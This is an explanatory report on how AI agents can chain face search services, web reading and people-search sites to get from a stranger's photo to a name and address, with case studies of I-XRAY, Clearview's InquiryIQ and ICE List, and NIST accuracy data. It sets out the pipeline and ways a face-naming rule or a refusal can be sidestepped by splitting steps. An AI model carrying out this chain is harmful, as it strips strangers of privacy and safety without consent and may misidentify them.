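# AI agents that use face search services to identify people

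## How face search works and what an AI agent can do with it

A face search service is a website or programming interface (API) that takes a photo of a face and returns other photos it matches to the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The best known are PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and Clearview AI. An AI agent is an AI assistant that acts in several steps, by browsing the web, running code or using other software. Many AI assistants decline to name a stranger from a photo, but an agent with access to a face search service does not need to recognise the face, because the service finds the matches and the agent only has to read the results.

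Suppose a user gives an agent a photo of a woman he saw on a train and asks who she is and where she lives. The agent could send the photo to a face search service, open the pages it links to, find her name in a caption, and search the web for that name until it finds an address. This is outside identification, because a third party's system, rather than the AI model, matches the face. Nobody has asked the woman whether she minds. Should the agent refuse? If it goes ahead, how could the company that runs the model notice, when the matching happened on someone else's computers?

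An AI agent is built on a language model, which on its own only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something such as open a page or upload a file. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which reads it and writes the next call. The full record of instructions, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. The provider is the company that runs the model, and it sees some or all of this traffic. There may also be an operator, a business or developer that builds a product on the model and may add its own tools.

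### From a photo to a list of matches

A face search service first finds the face in the photo and crops to it. A neural network then converts the crop into a face template, a list of numbers that can be compared with the templates of other faces. Developers train the network on many photos of many people so that it produces similar templates for photos of the same person and very different templates for photos of different people. Lighting, angle and haircut should affect the template as little as possible.

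Ekeland (2020), answering questions from the US House science committee as Clearview's lawyer, said that the company's network uses "512-points on an image" to compute what he called a vector or hash. The system then compares this vector with those already on file to find very similar images. The 512 points are most likely 512 numbers, a common length for a face template, rather than 512 spots on the face. Popular accounts that describe measuring the distances between eyes, nose and mouth are similarly simplified. Training determines which features the network encodes, and a single number in the vector usually has no plain meaning.

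Let q be the template of the uploaded photo and t₁ to t_N the templates in the index. The service computes a similarity s(q, tᵢ), often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It returns the photos for which s(q, tᵢ) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold it chooses, with the most similar first. With billions of templates, the service presumably tries to produce the same list using an approximate method that skips most of the comparisons.

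Engineers call this one-to-many search. A phone that unlocks by face does a one-to-one comparison between the face in front of it and the template on file. The difference matters because each additional comparison is another chance for a false match. If a network wrongly matched two different people only once in a billion comparisons (an invented rate, for illustration), a search against ten billion photos would still return about ten wrong faces. Even a person who appears nowhere in the index can get "matches", which are strangers who happen to score above τ.

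Some services tell users about this uncertainty. FaceCheck.ID grades its results from 50 to 100, according to its home page, *Reverse Image Search*. Scores of 90 and above count as a "certain" match, 83 to 89 as confident, 70 to 82 as uncertain and 50 to 69 as weak. Even a "certain" match is only a high similarity score, and the company also warns on the page that many unrelated people look alike.

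A face search returns a set of pictures and web page addresses. Ekeland's letter to the committee gives the example of a search in Clearview's app using a Rembrandt self-portrait in a Californian museum. The app returned 325 matching pictures from the internet, and tapping any of them opened the page where it appeared. The app did not label the sitter as Rembrandt. Clearview's position was that the investigator works out who the person is by following the links.

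Reverse image search, by contrast, looks for copies of a picture or for pictures that look like it, as Google Images does. If the photo from the train has never been online, a reverse image search will probably return other women in other trains, while a face search could return a photo of the same woman at a wedding ten years earlier. In *Eyematch.ai Launches Facial Recognition Search Platform*, EyeMatch AI (2026) uses this contrast to promote its new face search service, promising matches across changes of angle, lighting and context. (The press release also claims that ordinary image search looks only for exact copies, which understates what it can do.) The companies don't keep the two terms separate, though. PimEyes' home page is titled *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, and the title of FaceCheck.ID's home page also contains both terms. So a tool that its maker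 describes as "reverse image search" may or may not match faces, and someone reading an agent's trajectory would have to know which service the tool used.

Both kinds of search also differ from a model naming a face from its training data. A model that accepts images may have learned to connect a film star's face with her name from thousands of captioned pictures. It doesn't consult an index and has no source page to show. If a private person has only a few photos online, the model usually can't name them or will guess. A face search service can identify that person from a single indexed photo if the page it appears on gives their name.

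### The services and who can use them

PimEyes is open to the public. Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that two programmers in Poland founded it in 2017. At the time of the report, it had a staff of about 12, led by chief executive Giorgi Gobronidze, and blocked access from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, for fear that governments would use it against protesters. Its rules let people search only for themselves or for someone who consents, but Allyn found nothing that stops a user from searching for anyone else.

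PimEyes now advertises an index of more than 10 billion images and results in under five seconds. *PimEyes*, an entry in the investigative group Bellingcat's guide to research tools, reports that in 2022 Gobronidze put the number at no more than about 2.1 billion faces. Although one figure counts images and the other counts faces, the index has clearly grown several times over. The company's accuracy claims deserve less trust because its home page gives 99.5% in one place and 98% in another, with no definition beside either.

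Free users of PimEyes see matching faces but cannot open the pages they came from. The source links cost money. In October 2026 the German outlet netzpolitik.org reported, in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), that users in Germany pay 32.90 euros a month for up to 75 searches a day, with the service still online in spite of an EU ban that may well cover it. Dearer plans raise the limit to 125 searches a day or remove it. There is also an invite-only product, "OSINT by PimEyes", which Bellingcat describes as a platform for verified organisations such as law enforcement agencies, investigators and banks. (OSINT is short for open-source intelligence, research that uses publicly available material.)

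PimEyes has an opt-out form, but it does not always work. TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns* explains that an opt-out removes only the images PimEyes has already indexed, so the same face can reappear when its crawler finds another photo. The report describes how Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, discovered through PimEyes that explicit photos of her were online. PimEyes emailed her to confirm the removal, but about a month later journalists still found the images in its results. Allyn also reported tests in which opting out did not reliably keep a person out of the results.

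FaceCheck.ID states its purpose more bluntly, with the heading "Find People Online by Photo" on its home page. The page says it searches social media, news and blogs, videos, mugshots, and sites about sex offenders and scammers. PimEyes says it leaves out social media, although Bellingcat notes that netzpolitik.org still found social media photos among its results in 2020. FaceCheck.ID's home page doesn't give a total for its index. The company takes removal requests and says it trains its system not to index children's faces. Searching is free, but seeing the results takes credits, which Bellingcat's *FaceCheck.ID* says users can buy only with cryptocurrency. *About FaceCheck ID*, a page in the third-party directory ToolJunction, lists the smallest package at US$6 for 12 searches, or 50 cents each, but this price is less certain because it doesn't come from the company.

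Clearview AI has the largest index of the three and the narrowest clientele. In its early sales pitch to police, the company said it had more than 3 billion images from news media, mugshot sites and public social media. By June 2024 it had 50 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, and the trade publication's current company profile, *Clearview AI*, gives a total of more than 70 billion. That is still short of the company's own forecast. In 2022, ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* reported that Clearview expected to have 100 billion face prints within a year, enough to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable.

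Ekeland told Congress in 2020 that only federal, state and local law enforcement agencies could use Clearview's search. Clearview's current profile adds other government agencies and the military. Prices are set by contract. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* lists a $225,000 contract with US Customs and Border Protection that WIRED reported in February 2026. Illinois residents can block their faces from the search through an online form, which Clearview agreed to maintain when it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. Edelson, a law firm, explains the form to residents. The man with the photo from the train could not get a Clearview account, and neither could his agent, but a police department's agent might be able to.

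New face search services keep appearing, such as Eyematch.ai, which opened in March 2026. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* offers a few free searches, then plans from $5 a week. It searches the same six kinds of source as FaceCheck.ID. It is often hard to tell who runs such sites. Indicator sent a questionnaire to nine web-based face search services; three filled it in and a fourth replied by email.

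For AI agents, the most important difference between these companies is whether they offer face search to software as well as to people. PimEyes states on its home page that it is available only through its own website, with no mobile apps, no bots on the messaging service Telegram and no subscriptions through other platforms. FaceCheck.ID has a "Face Search API" in its main menu. Biometric Update's *FaceCheck launches API to bring face biometrics web searches to developers* reported that when the API launched in October 2022, developers could build face search into their own apps and websites for US$0.30 a search. At least one smaller rival also sells a developer plan, with face search available only in some regions. Clearview AI's *Advancing Public Safety* has advertised a "Developer API" to businesses, but this appears to be a licence for the matching algorithm, for jobs like verifying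 a bank customer, without access to Clearview's 70 billion web photos.

A developer can therefore buy face search to build into an app, though not from PimEyes, whose policy excludes apps that would resell its results. This policy is a weaker barrier to an agent that operates a web browser, because the agent uses the same website as a human customer.

### From a match to an address

Getting from the photo to the woman's front door takes four steps.

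1. Someone, or some piece of software, submits the photo to a face search service.
2. The service returns matching photos with links to their sources.
3. Someone reads the linked pages and finds a name.
4. Someone searches for that name and joins up what they find: employer, relatives, social media accounts, home address. This is profiling.

The first two steps take seconds. The third depends on luck and on how much the person has left online. In ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool — and that’s a problem*, a reporter ran several co-workers' selfies through PimEyes with their permission. She found pictures of her boss's wedding and of another manager adopting a dog, and in multiple cases needed only "a click or two" to get from a face to a name. She could tell at once whether a match was right because she already knew these people, a check that isn't available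 with strangers. Bellingcat says researchers using FaceCheck.ID must first decide whether the matched images show the person they are looking for, and only then study each page for details such as usernames and locations. It also warns them never to rely on face search alone.

An error at this point carries into every later step. If the third step yields the name of a lookalike, the fourth produces an accurate profile of the wrong woman. Even a correct match can lead to a wrong name, because the name on a page may belong to the photographer or to someone else in the picture.

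In the fourth step, the agent can use ordinary search engines, social networks and people-search sites, which show or sell a named person's addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names. None of these needs a photo, so the task is now the same as any other background research on a named person, and it may show no sign of having started with a face.

Face search services find web pages that show a matching face and leave the customer to work out the person's name. They rely heavily on this division when they defend themselves in public. "We don't identify people," Gobronidze told Allyn, saying that PimEyes identifies websites. Ekeland made the same argument for Clearview, writing that its app does not match names to photos. This is partly accurate as a description of the software, but it is a weak defence even when the customer is human, since Allyn found that working out the name takes little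 detective work. It is weaker still when the customer is an AI agent, because reading twenty web pages and picking out the name that recurs is tedious for a person but close to an ideal task for a language model.

Clearview has a prototype, InquiryIQ, that takes a face search result and searches the internet for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, accounts and associates, according to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

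An AI provider could reverse Gobronidze's argument and say that the face search service recognised the face, not its model, and that the name came from a public web page. The model might even pass the photo along as a file without ever examining the face. A rule against naming people from their faces, taken literally, might not apply to any single step the agent carries out, even though the user ends up with the woman's name and address.

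### Four arrangements

An agent can enter this chain at different points, and the entry point affects how much the agent's provider can see and what the agent would prevent by refusing. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

In an agent upload, the user attaches a photo and asks a question. The agent then opens a face search site in a browser or calls the service's API, submits the photo, follows the links and compiles a profile. The user would normally need a paid account with the service for the agent to see the full results.

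An operator tool is one that a business or developer builds around a face search service and gives to a model. For example, a dating-safety app might use FaceCheck.ID's API to check whether a match is using someone else's pictures. The model calls the operator's software, which sends the photo to the face search service and returns the results to the model. The operator decides how to describe the tool to the model and how much of the results to pass along, so the model might receive forty links or just a name. InquiryIQ is similar, except that the face search company is building the AI product itself.

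In a user handoff, the user runs the face search and gives the agent only the result, such as a name or a link to a company's staff page. The agent never receives an image of the face. A stalker who found a woman's name through PimEyes and an old friend who wants to mail her a wedding invitation could use the same words to ask the agent where she lives.

A user can run an agent without an AI provider by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running it on their own computer. Unless the user has also built an index of faces, the agent still sends the photo to a face search service, which is then the only company that sees it. The developer can shape how the model behaves before releasing it, but can't monitor what it does afterwards.

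| Arrangement | Who sends the photo to the face search service | What the AI provider can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent upload | The agent | The photo, the upload, the matches and the research that follows, so far as they pass through its systems |
| Operator tool | The operator's software, when the model calls it | The tool's description, the call, and whatever the tool returns to the model |
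| User handoff | The user | A link or a name, then ordinary web research |
| Local run | The agent, on the user's machine | Nothing |

These cases can turn into one another. If an agent declines to upload a photo, the user can pay for a subscription, run the search himself and come back with a name within a few minutes, which turns an agent upload into a user handoff. The agent may then still do the slow work of reading and profiling, unless it connects the new request with the one it just declined.

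## Documented cases, from I-XRAY to Clearview's InquiryIQ

At the end of September 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, posted a video in which they greeted strangers by name. They had connected camera glasses to a face search service, a language model and a people-search site, and they called the result I-XRAY. It is still the best documented case of software getting from a stranger's face to a home address without a person doing the steps in between. The two other cases with enough detail to examine are Clearview AI's InquiryIQ prototype and a campaign by activists to name masked US immigration officers.

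### I-XRAY

In *I-XRAY*, a short document that accompanied the video, Nguyen and Ardayfio describe five stages, each built on an existing product. The first is the camera. They used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which look almost the same as ordinary glasses, but note that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked as well.

The second stage is face search. According to Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*, the glasses sent live video to Instagram, and a computer program took screenshots of the stream and uploaded them to PimEyes. (The students also mention FaceCheck.ID, but found PimEyes the most accurate in their tests.)

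In the third stage, the software copied the pages that PimEyes linked to, and a language model worked out the person's name, occupation and other details. The software then looked up the name on a people-search site, which gave a home address, a phone number, an age and the names of relatives. Finally, it used the phone number to look up two digits of the person's Social Security number.

Context identifies the language model as ChatGPT. It was used to connect details across articles, for example by matching a name in one with a face or an employer in another. Nguyen and Ardayfio credit this step with making the whole process automatic.

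The model doesn't seem to have needed the photo. If it received only the text of the pages, OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, would have seen some web text and a request to work out who it was about, so a rule against naming people from their faces would not have applied. I-XRAY was not quite an agent, because the students' code fixed the order of the steps. The model didn't choose which site to open next or call the face search service itself.

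Reports of the speed differ slightly. Context reports that getting a name took just under two minutes, while Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’* reports that the students claimed a minute and a half for the whole process in the video. The students told Context that a large company with its own camera feed and database could cut this to ten seconds, and that ChatGPT was an inefficient choice for the reading. These were their guesses, but a faster system is plausible because a general chatbot and a public website are both slow components.

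*Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) describes a scene at Harvard's subway station. Ardayfio walks up to a woman he has never met, greets her by name, holds out his hand and suggests that they met through the Cambridge Community Foundation. "Oh, yeah," she answers, and gets up with a smile.

Kashif Hoda had a similar encounter as he boarded a train at Harvard Square. *Dox Glasses*, a podcast episode by Tatter, Vaitkus and colleagues from the Boston radio station WBUR, describes how a young man said he recognised Hoda and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask who the man was, and he found out a month later from the video.

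In both scenes, a name and one true detail were enough to make a stranger seem like an acquaintance, without the home address. The woman's reply suggests she filled in the missing memory herself. A fraudster or a stalker could approach someone the same way, so the danger begins at the third stage, before the software has looked up anything most people would consider sensitive.

PC Gamer's *Harvard students make utterly dystopic smart glasses that can instantly dox anyone* points out two mistakes in the students' own video. I-XRAY mistook one student for their twin and gave a completely wrong name for another. Confusing twins is an understandable face-matching error, but the video doesn't show whether the wrong name came from a false match or a misread page. The two errors are weak evidence of the system's accuracy, because the students chose the clips and didn't report how many attempts they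 made.

The test subjects were also a favourable sample. The students tested the glasses around campus, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which hosted a discussion with them. Students and staff at a famous university tend to have team photos, award notices and staff pages online. The later steps drew on US public records, including voter registration data. In a country without cheap people-search sites, the same software would more often find only a name.

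#### Was anyone harmed?

Nobody has reported being stalked or robbed because of I-XRAY, but whether the tests themselves were harmful depends on what counts as harm. The OECD's AI incidents monitor collects news reports and sorts them into "incidents", where harm has happened, and "hazards", where it plausibly could. Its page on I-XRAY, *Harvard Students Use Meta Ray-Ban Glasses for AI-Powered Doxing*, has the overall label "incident", on the ground that the students had already violated people's privacy. But several of the news reports on the same page are labelled "hazard". The explanation beside NBC Boston's report is that the students had shown a risk but no actual harm.

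These labels are partly the work of AI, and the OECD doesn't present them as its official view, so they carry little authority. But the question of when harm begins affects what an assistant should refuse. If harm begins when someone uses the information, most identifications are harmless and an assistant should worry about the user's intentions. But if identifying someone without their consent is already harmful, every successful search on a stranger counts. Hoda's case falls somewhere in between, because the students used what they found to deceive him but didn't threaten him or take anything.

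#### The decision to publish the video but not the code

Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote the code in four days but spent a month deciding whether to post the video. They told Henkel and Kremer that they had consulted about four times as many people as they normally would. They kept the code private and linked the video to instructions for removing oneself from PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and several people-search sites. When the story broke, 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported both the tests on unsuspecting people and the decision not to release the code.

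Ardayfio defended the decision with a rough calculation. The video had more than 20 million views, and he estimated that the people who now knew such a tool was possible outnumbered those who might misuse it by several orders of magnitude. He compared numbers of people when he should have compared harm and benefit. One determined stalker can do far more damage to one person than a viewer gains from learning that PimEyes exists, unless the viewer then opts out. It is unknown how many viewers opted out. Ardayfio also told Context that he expected others to try to recreate the system, possibly for bad purposes.

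The opt-out instructions have limits too. The students insisted that people could erase themselves from these services, but privacy experts mentioned by Henkel and Kremer doubted this. Journalists' tests of PimEyes' opt-out, described earlier, support the experts. The students conceded that other face search services could appear without an opt-out.

Gobronidze, PimEyes' chief executive, told Biometric Update that the students had "unintentionally provided a blueprint for malicious individuals". PimEyes banned two accounts linked to them and was investigating six more. Gobronidze also said that anyone who wanted to identify people this way on a large scale would need access through an API, which PimEyes doesn't allow.

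The I-XRAY students had no API either, but their program still sent screenshots to PimEyes automatically. The lack of an API may well limit a business that wants to run millions of searches, but it didn't protect the woman in the subway station. The bans came only after the video had made the project famous. PimEyes promised further safeguards, which may have made the same method harder since, although nobody seems to have published a test of them.

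Meta responded that the software would work with photos from any camera, as the students also said. Each company whose product was part of the chain could attribute responsibility to another part. Gobronidze told Context that the people who publish the photos were responsible, not the search engines that index them.

### InquiryIQ

Clearview AI built InquiryIQ to take over the research that follows a face search. WIRED reported on the prototype in September 2026, using files that Clearview's login page had been sending to visitors' browsers before they logged in. The files contained thousands of lines of code for InquiryIQ's interface. Antipov (2026) summarises the findings for the Russian security site SecurityLab in *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* ("Orwell never even suspected anything like this"). The files didn't include the code that runs on Clearview's servers, so they show much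 of what the designers wanted but give no evidence of how well InquiryIQ works.

An investigator begins with an ordinary Clearview search and selects some of the information it returns. The investigator can also add the person's age, sex, race, hair colour and eye colour, which, according to the interface, help the AI make more accurate decisions in later searches. InquiryIQ then works by itself, searching the web for pages and images, opening what it finds, and running Clearview's facial recognition on the photographs.

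The tool produces what Clearview calls a "Candidate Graph", a map of the people the face might belong to and their possible associates. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, it also compiles possible phone numbers and arrest histories.

InquiryIQ is much closer to an agent than I-XRAY was. I-XRAY searched for a face once and then worked from the name, while InquiryIQ can run another face search whenever it finds a new photo, and what it finds on one page can determine what it looks for next. It can therefore affect more people. If the suspect appears in a conference photo beside a colleague, the software could search for the colleague's face and add her to the graph, even though no officer decided to investigate her.

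Antipov reports that Clearview connected several language models for its experiments, and that the interface offered options from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Bedrock gives customers access to models from different developers, so its name doesn't identify a particular model. Clearview's chief executive said the menu let the company's developers compare models and was not meant for police. The company also says it hasn't decided whether any particular model is suitable, and there's no sign that an xAI model was chosen for a product.

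No harm from InquiryIQ is on record, and if Clearview's account is right, there could hardly be any yet. The company told WIRED that InquiryIQ is an internal prototype, that it has never pitched or shipped the tool to customers, and that no law enforcement agency has used it. Nothing so far contradicts this. Clearview also said it has no current plans to release the tool in its present form, which leaves open a release in a different form.

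The idea predates the prototype. In 2020, Clearview's lawyer assured Congress that the app did not match names to photos. In August of that year, the company applied for a patent on a system that could. According to Biometric Update, the patent, granted in 2022, covers collecting faces and personal information from the web, then retrieving a name, address, phone number and email address for a likely match. It also mentions "face-based background checks" and working out relationships between people who appear in the same picture. A patent doesn't prove that a company built what it describes, and in April 2022 Clearview was still saying publicly that it was up to the investigator to follow the links, a job that InquiryIQ would mostly automate.

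US Customs and Border Protection, a Clearview customer, has an obvious use for InquiryIQ. In February 2026, it asked for 15 Clearview licences for Border Patrol intelligence staff, whose work includes mapping networks of people. Biometric Update found no public evidence that the agency has received InquiryIQ. Clearview also already lets investigators save a face search and get an alert when a new matching image appears. This feature could matter more in the long run, because if each alert started a new round of automated research, the search for a person would continue indefinitely. No one has shown that Clearview has connected the alerts to automated research.

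#### The audit problem

The interface warns that demographic details, social media accounts and arrest records found automatically may be wrong. Before adding a result to a person's profile, the investigator has to confirm that they have checked it independently. This requirement is sensible, but an officer could easily check only that the web page InquiryIQ found does mention an arrest, and not that the man on the page is the man in the original photo. That identification may depend on a face match made several steps earlier.

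Errors build up along such a chain. If each further face search had a 2 percent chance of adding a wrong person (an invented rate, for illustration) and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in n searches would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64 percent for 50 searches. A careful agent might catch some of these mistakes by comparing sources, but an agent that treats the wrong person's page as a reason for its next search might make more.

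Clearview stores the photo, the purpose and the user's identity for each face search, and says that courts and oversight bodies can see these records. The records cover most of what the software does in an ordinary search. An auditor of InquiryIQ would also need records of the sites the agent searched, the photographs it examined, the further face matches it ran, and the identities it considered and rejected. The rejected identities matter because a defence lawyer may want to know whether the software found another person who fitted just as well.

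Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and says that automation could leave clearer records of how investigators found their information, Gulf News reported. The claim has some merit, since software can log each step automatically, while a detective who spends a week clicking through websites rarely writes down every page. Antipov makes the same point, on the condition that the system logs everything.

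Investigators can't repair an incomplete log of an InquiryIQ search by running the search again a year later. Generative models don't always follow the same line of reasoning twice, and some of the pages will probably have changed or disappeared. Without a complete log made at the time, an investigator using InquiryIQ could know less about how a name came up than one who had done the research by hand.

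### Masked immigration officers

The third case is ICE List, a website that Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded in June 2025 to publish the names of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) staff. Many ICE officers wear masks during arrests. Skinner told Politico that he and his volunteers had used AI to identify officers from videos of those arrests.

Before searching for a face, the group uses AI to reconstruct the part that the mask hides, a step the other two cases lack. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* reports Skinner's estimate that they had identified at least 20 masked officials, and his claim that the technique works if about 35 percent of the face is visible. The reconstructed face is then run through facial recognition, which Dupré, in *Uno Reverse*, also describes as part of the process. The AI works mainly on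 the picture, with no reported role for a language model, and volunteers seem to do the rest.

There is good reason to doubt the results. When a video shows a man with his nose, mouth and chin covered, the software fills in plausible features based on the faces in its training data. The search then looks for people who resemble this partly invented face. A high similarity score is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the search found the right man, because the match may be to the invented features.

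Skinner supplied the figures himself, and ICE did not comment to Politico on whether the identifications were correct. Its spokesperson said that the masks "are for safety, not secrecy" and that the lists put officers' lives in danger. A wrong name would also endanger someone with no connection to ICE. Techdirt, which has little sympathy for masked officers, was still unhappy about the project.

Most of the names on ICE List did not come from masked faces. When Politico reported, the site had published more than 100 names, including those of office staff who never appear in arrest videos. In January 2026, after an ICE agent shot a woman in Minneapolis, a Department of Homeland Security employee gave Skinner the personal information of roughly 4,500 ICE and Border Patrol staff, according to Manríquez (2026). That is more than 200 times the number of officers he had claimed to identify from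 their faces. One person with access to a staff database was far more useful than face search for getting names in bulk. But face search can put a name to the particular person in a particular video, which a list of names can't do by itself.

### No confirmed case with a mainstream assistant

As of October 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a mainstream assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, uploading a stranger's face to a face search service at a user's request. I-XRAY is the closest case because a commercial language model supplied the name, but the students' own program uploaded the face. The table shows who did what.

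| Case | Language model's part | Who ran the face search | What came out | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-XRAY | Read the matched pages and picked out the name | The students' program, through PimEyes | Name, address, phone number, relatives, part of a Social Security number | Strangers identified and deceived without consent; nothing worse reported |
| InquiryIQ | Browses, searches and compiles a profile | An investigator first, then the software, through Clearview | Possible identities, associates, addresses, accounts and arrests | None known; Clearview says police have never used it |
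| Masked officers | None reported; other AI rebuilds the face | Skinner's group | Names on a public website | Accuracy unconfirmed; ICE says officers' lives are at risk |

The missing case is little reassurance, given how the known ones came to light. The students posted a video, Skinner gives interviews, and Clearview left its code where outsiders could read it. A man who asks an agent to find a woman he saw on a train has no reason to announce it, and she has no way to detect it. Hoda talked to the person who had identified him and still didn't know until he saw the video.

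A face search service may not notice either if the agent uses a paying customer's account on the ordinary website. The agent's provider is in the best position to know, since it may have a log of the agent's actions, but the public won't learn of such cases unless the provider looks for them and reports them.

New Zealand's police audited their staff's internet use and found almost 400 visits to PimEyes in 2023, before they blocked the site that May, and almost 300 to FaceCheck.ID. They couldn't determine what staff had done there. According to Biometric Update, they argued that too little data was transferred for significant use. That may be right, but the police inferred it from traffic, and they had no count of the faces searched even though they fully controlled their own network.

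The cases are therefore good evidence that the chain works. I-XRAY showed that it worked on at least some people in one American city, with 2024 technology and four days of programming. An agent that can already browse and read would presumably need less custom code, though none of the cases demonstrates this. The cases don't show how often people use the chain, because three projects that became news can't represent an unknown number of private searches.

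Average harm is just as hard to estimate, because there are no figures for the total harm or the total number of searches. News coverage can skew an estimate in either direction, since it leaves out both harmless uses, such as a woman checking that her date is using his real name, and undetected harmful ones, such as a stalker whose victim never learns how he found her. Henkel and Kremer mention reports that people have used PimEyes to stalk women and young girls. Those reports show that face search can do serious damage without an AI agent. How much harm an agent would add depends on how many people now give up because the work is slow, and on how reliably the agent can do each step for them.

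## Measurements of each step: matching, naming and profiling

Researchers have measured face matching much better than naming or profiling. Independent tests of face matching go back years. The useful evidence here on naming and profiling comes from two studies published in 2026, and neither starts with an image of a face.

### Matching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs regular independent tests of face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on pictures that it keeps private. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) defines two error rates for one-to-many searches. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of people in the database whom the software fails to return above its threshold. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not in the database for whom the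 software returns somebody anyway. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The best software rarely misses when the portraits are good. In 2019 NIST reported that the most accurate algorithms, searching 12 million people, failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. Ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures explained many of these failures. By July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC's software missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, at a false positive rate of one search in a thousand. This test was harder than the 2019 one because the right face had to score above a threshold as well as appear on the list.

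The most recent figures are less clear. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* covers a round from August 2025 in which ROC, a US developer, matched photos from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks against 1.6 million faces. The article gives ROC's miss rate as just below 0.001 percent. That would be about a hundred times better than the 2019 result, and I suspect the figure should be a proportion of 0.001, or 0.1%. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top performance in the latest round, but a high ranking doesn't show how often a system makes errors.

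These tests overstate how well a face search service would perform, because a traveller at a kiosk stands still and looks into the camera, and the woman on the train did neither. NIST's video tests are closer to her case. Hom and colleagues report the 2024 results for 31 algorithms from 11 developers. At a self-boarding gate, with 48,000 people in the database, the best miss rate rounded to zero. On television footage of celebrities it was 20%, even though the database held only 935 people and the limit on false positives was looser. The celebrities often had their heads turned, and their database pictures were also uncontrolled, much like pictures on the web. In 2015, the best miss rate on the same footage was 62%.

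A missed match protects the person in the photo because the agent finds nothing. False matches are more dangerous, and the similarity score is not always enough to distinguish them from true ones. For at least 5% of the images in NIST's 2019 tests, the right person often ranked first, but with a score so low that the match could as easily have been false. A human had to decide whether such matches were correct, and an agent would now make that decision instead.

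#### False matches and the size of the index

The earlier example, in which a search of ten billion photos returned about ten wrong faces, follows from a simple formula:

expected false matches = index size × false match rate per comparison

| Faces in the index | One false match per million comparisons | One per billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 10 |

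NIST's one-to-one tests use a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That rate is suitable for unlocking a phone, but a search of a billion faces at the same rate would wrongly match about a thousand strangers.

A service can set a much stricter threshold, and presumably does. NEC's 2024 result, at a false positive rate of one search in a thousand, gives a rough idea of what is possible. If the database held 1.6 million faces (an assumption borrowed from the ROC test), the false match rate per comparison would be about 0.001 ÷ 1,600,000, or six in ten billion. At the same threshold, a search of 10 billion faces would return about six strangers on average. With an even stricter threshold, the service would miss more of the poor pictures.

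Rates this low are also hard to verify. ROC argued in a talk at a NIST conference that one-to-one tests should look at rates of one in ten million and one in a hundred million, and acknowledged that this would take a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion independent comparisons between different people with no false matches. Pairing each of 100,000 people with every other yields about five billion comparisons, but they aren't independent, because one person with a common sort of face can cause many of the errors.

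The formula gives an average, but in practice false matches cluster. An index of web photos may hold thirty pictures of the same lookalike. If one scores above the threshold, several others probably will too, and they will all lead to the same wrong name. An agent that picks the most frequent name could then report the wrong person with high confidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also reports that these systems make more mistakes for some groups, including Black people, women, East Asians and older people. It describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The picture was too poor to expect a reliable match, but the people using the software treated the result as an identification.

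#### What 99.5% could mean

NIST tests algorithms that developers choose to submit, not public websites with their own indexes. PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID and Clearview AI are not among the 11 developers in the video evaluation. PimEyes advertises a figure of 99.5% without defining it, so it could mean several things.

A 0.5% error rate can't apply to each comparison, because a search of 10 billion images would then produce 50 million false matches.

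It could mean that when a person is in the index, the search finds them 99.5% of the time. A miss rate of 0.5% is believable for clear portraits. For candid pictures, it would be far better than the best result on NIST's celebrity footage, which came from a far smaller index.

It could also mean that 99.5% of the results show the right person. That figure would depend heavily on who was searching. An actor with hundreds of photos online might see one stranger in the results, while someone with no photos online would see only strangers, if the search returned anything.

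A fair test would need two groups of volunteers, one with photos in the index and one without. The second group is harder to recruit because few people can be sure that they appear nowhere on the web. Reporters who try a service on their colleagues, as ABC 17 News did, learn only about people whose photos are in the index.

### Naming

A direct test of naming would give an agent the pages from real face searches and count how often it produced the right name, a wrong name or no name. Wrong names and missing names need separate counts, because an agent that gives no name when the pages are inconclusive does much less damage than one that guesses. I-XRAY automated this step, but its creators published no such count.

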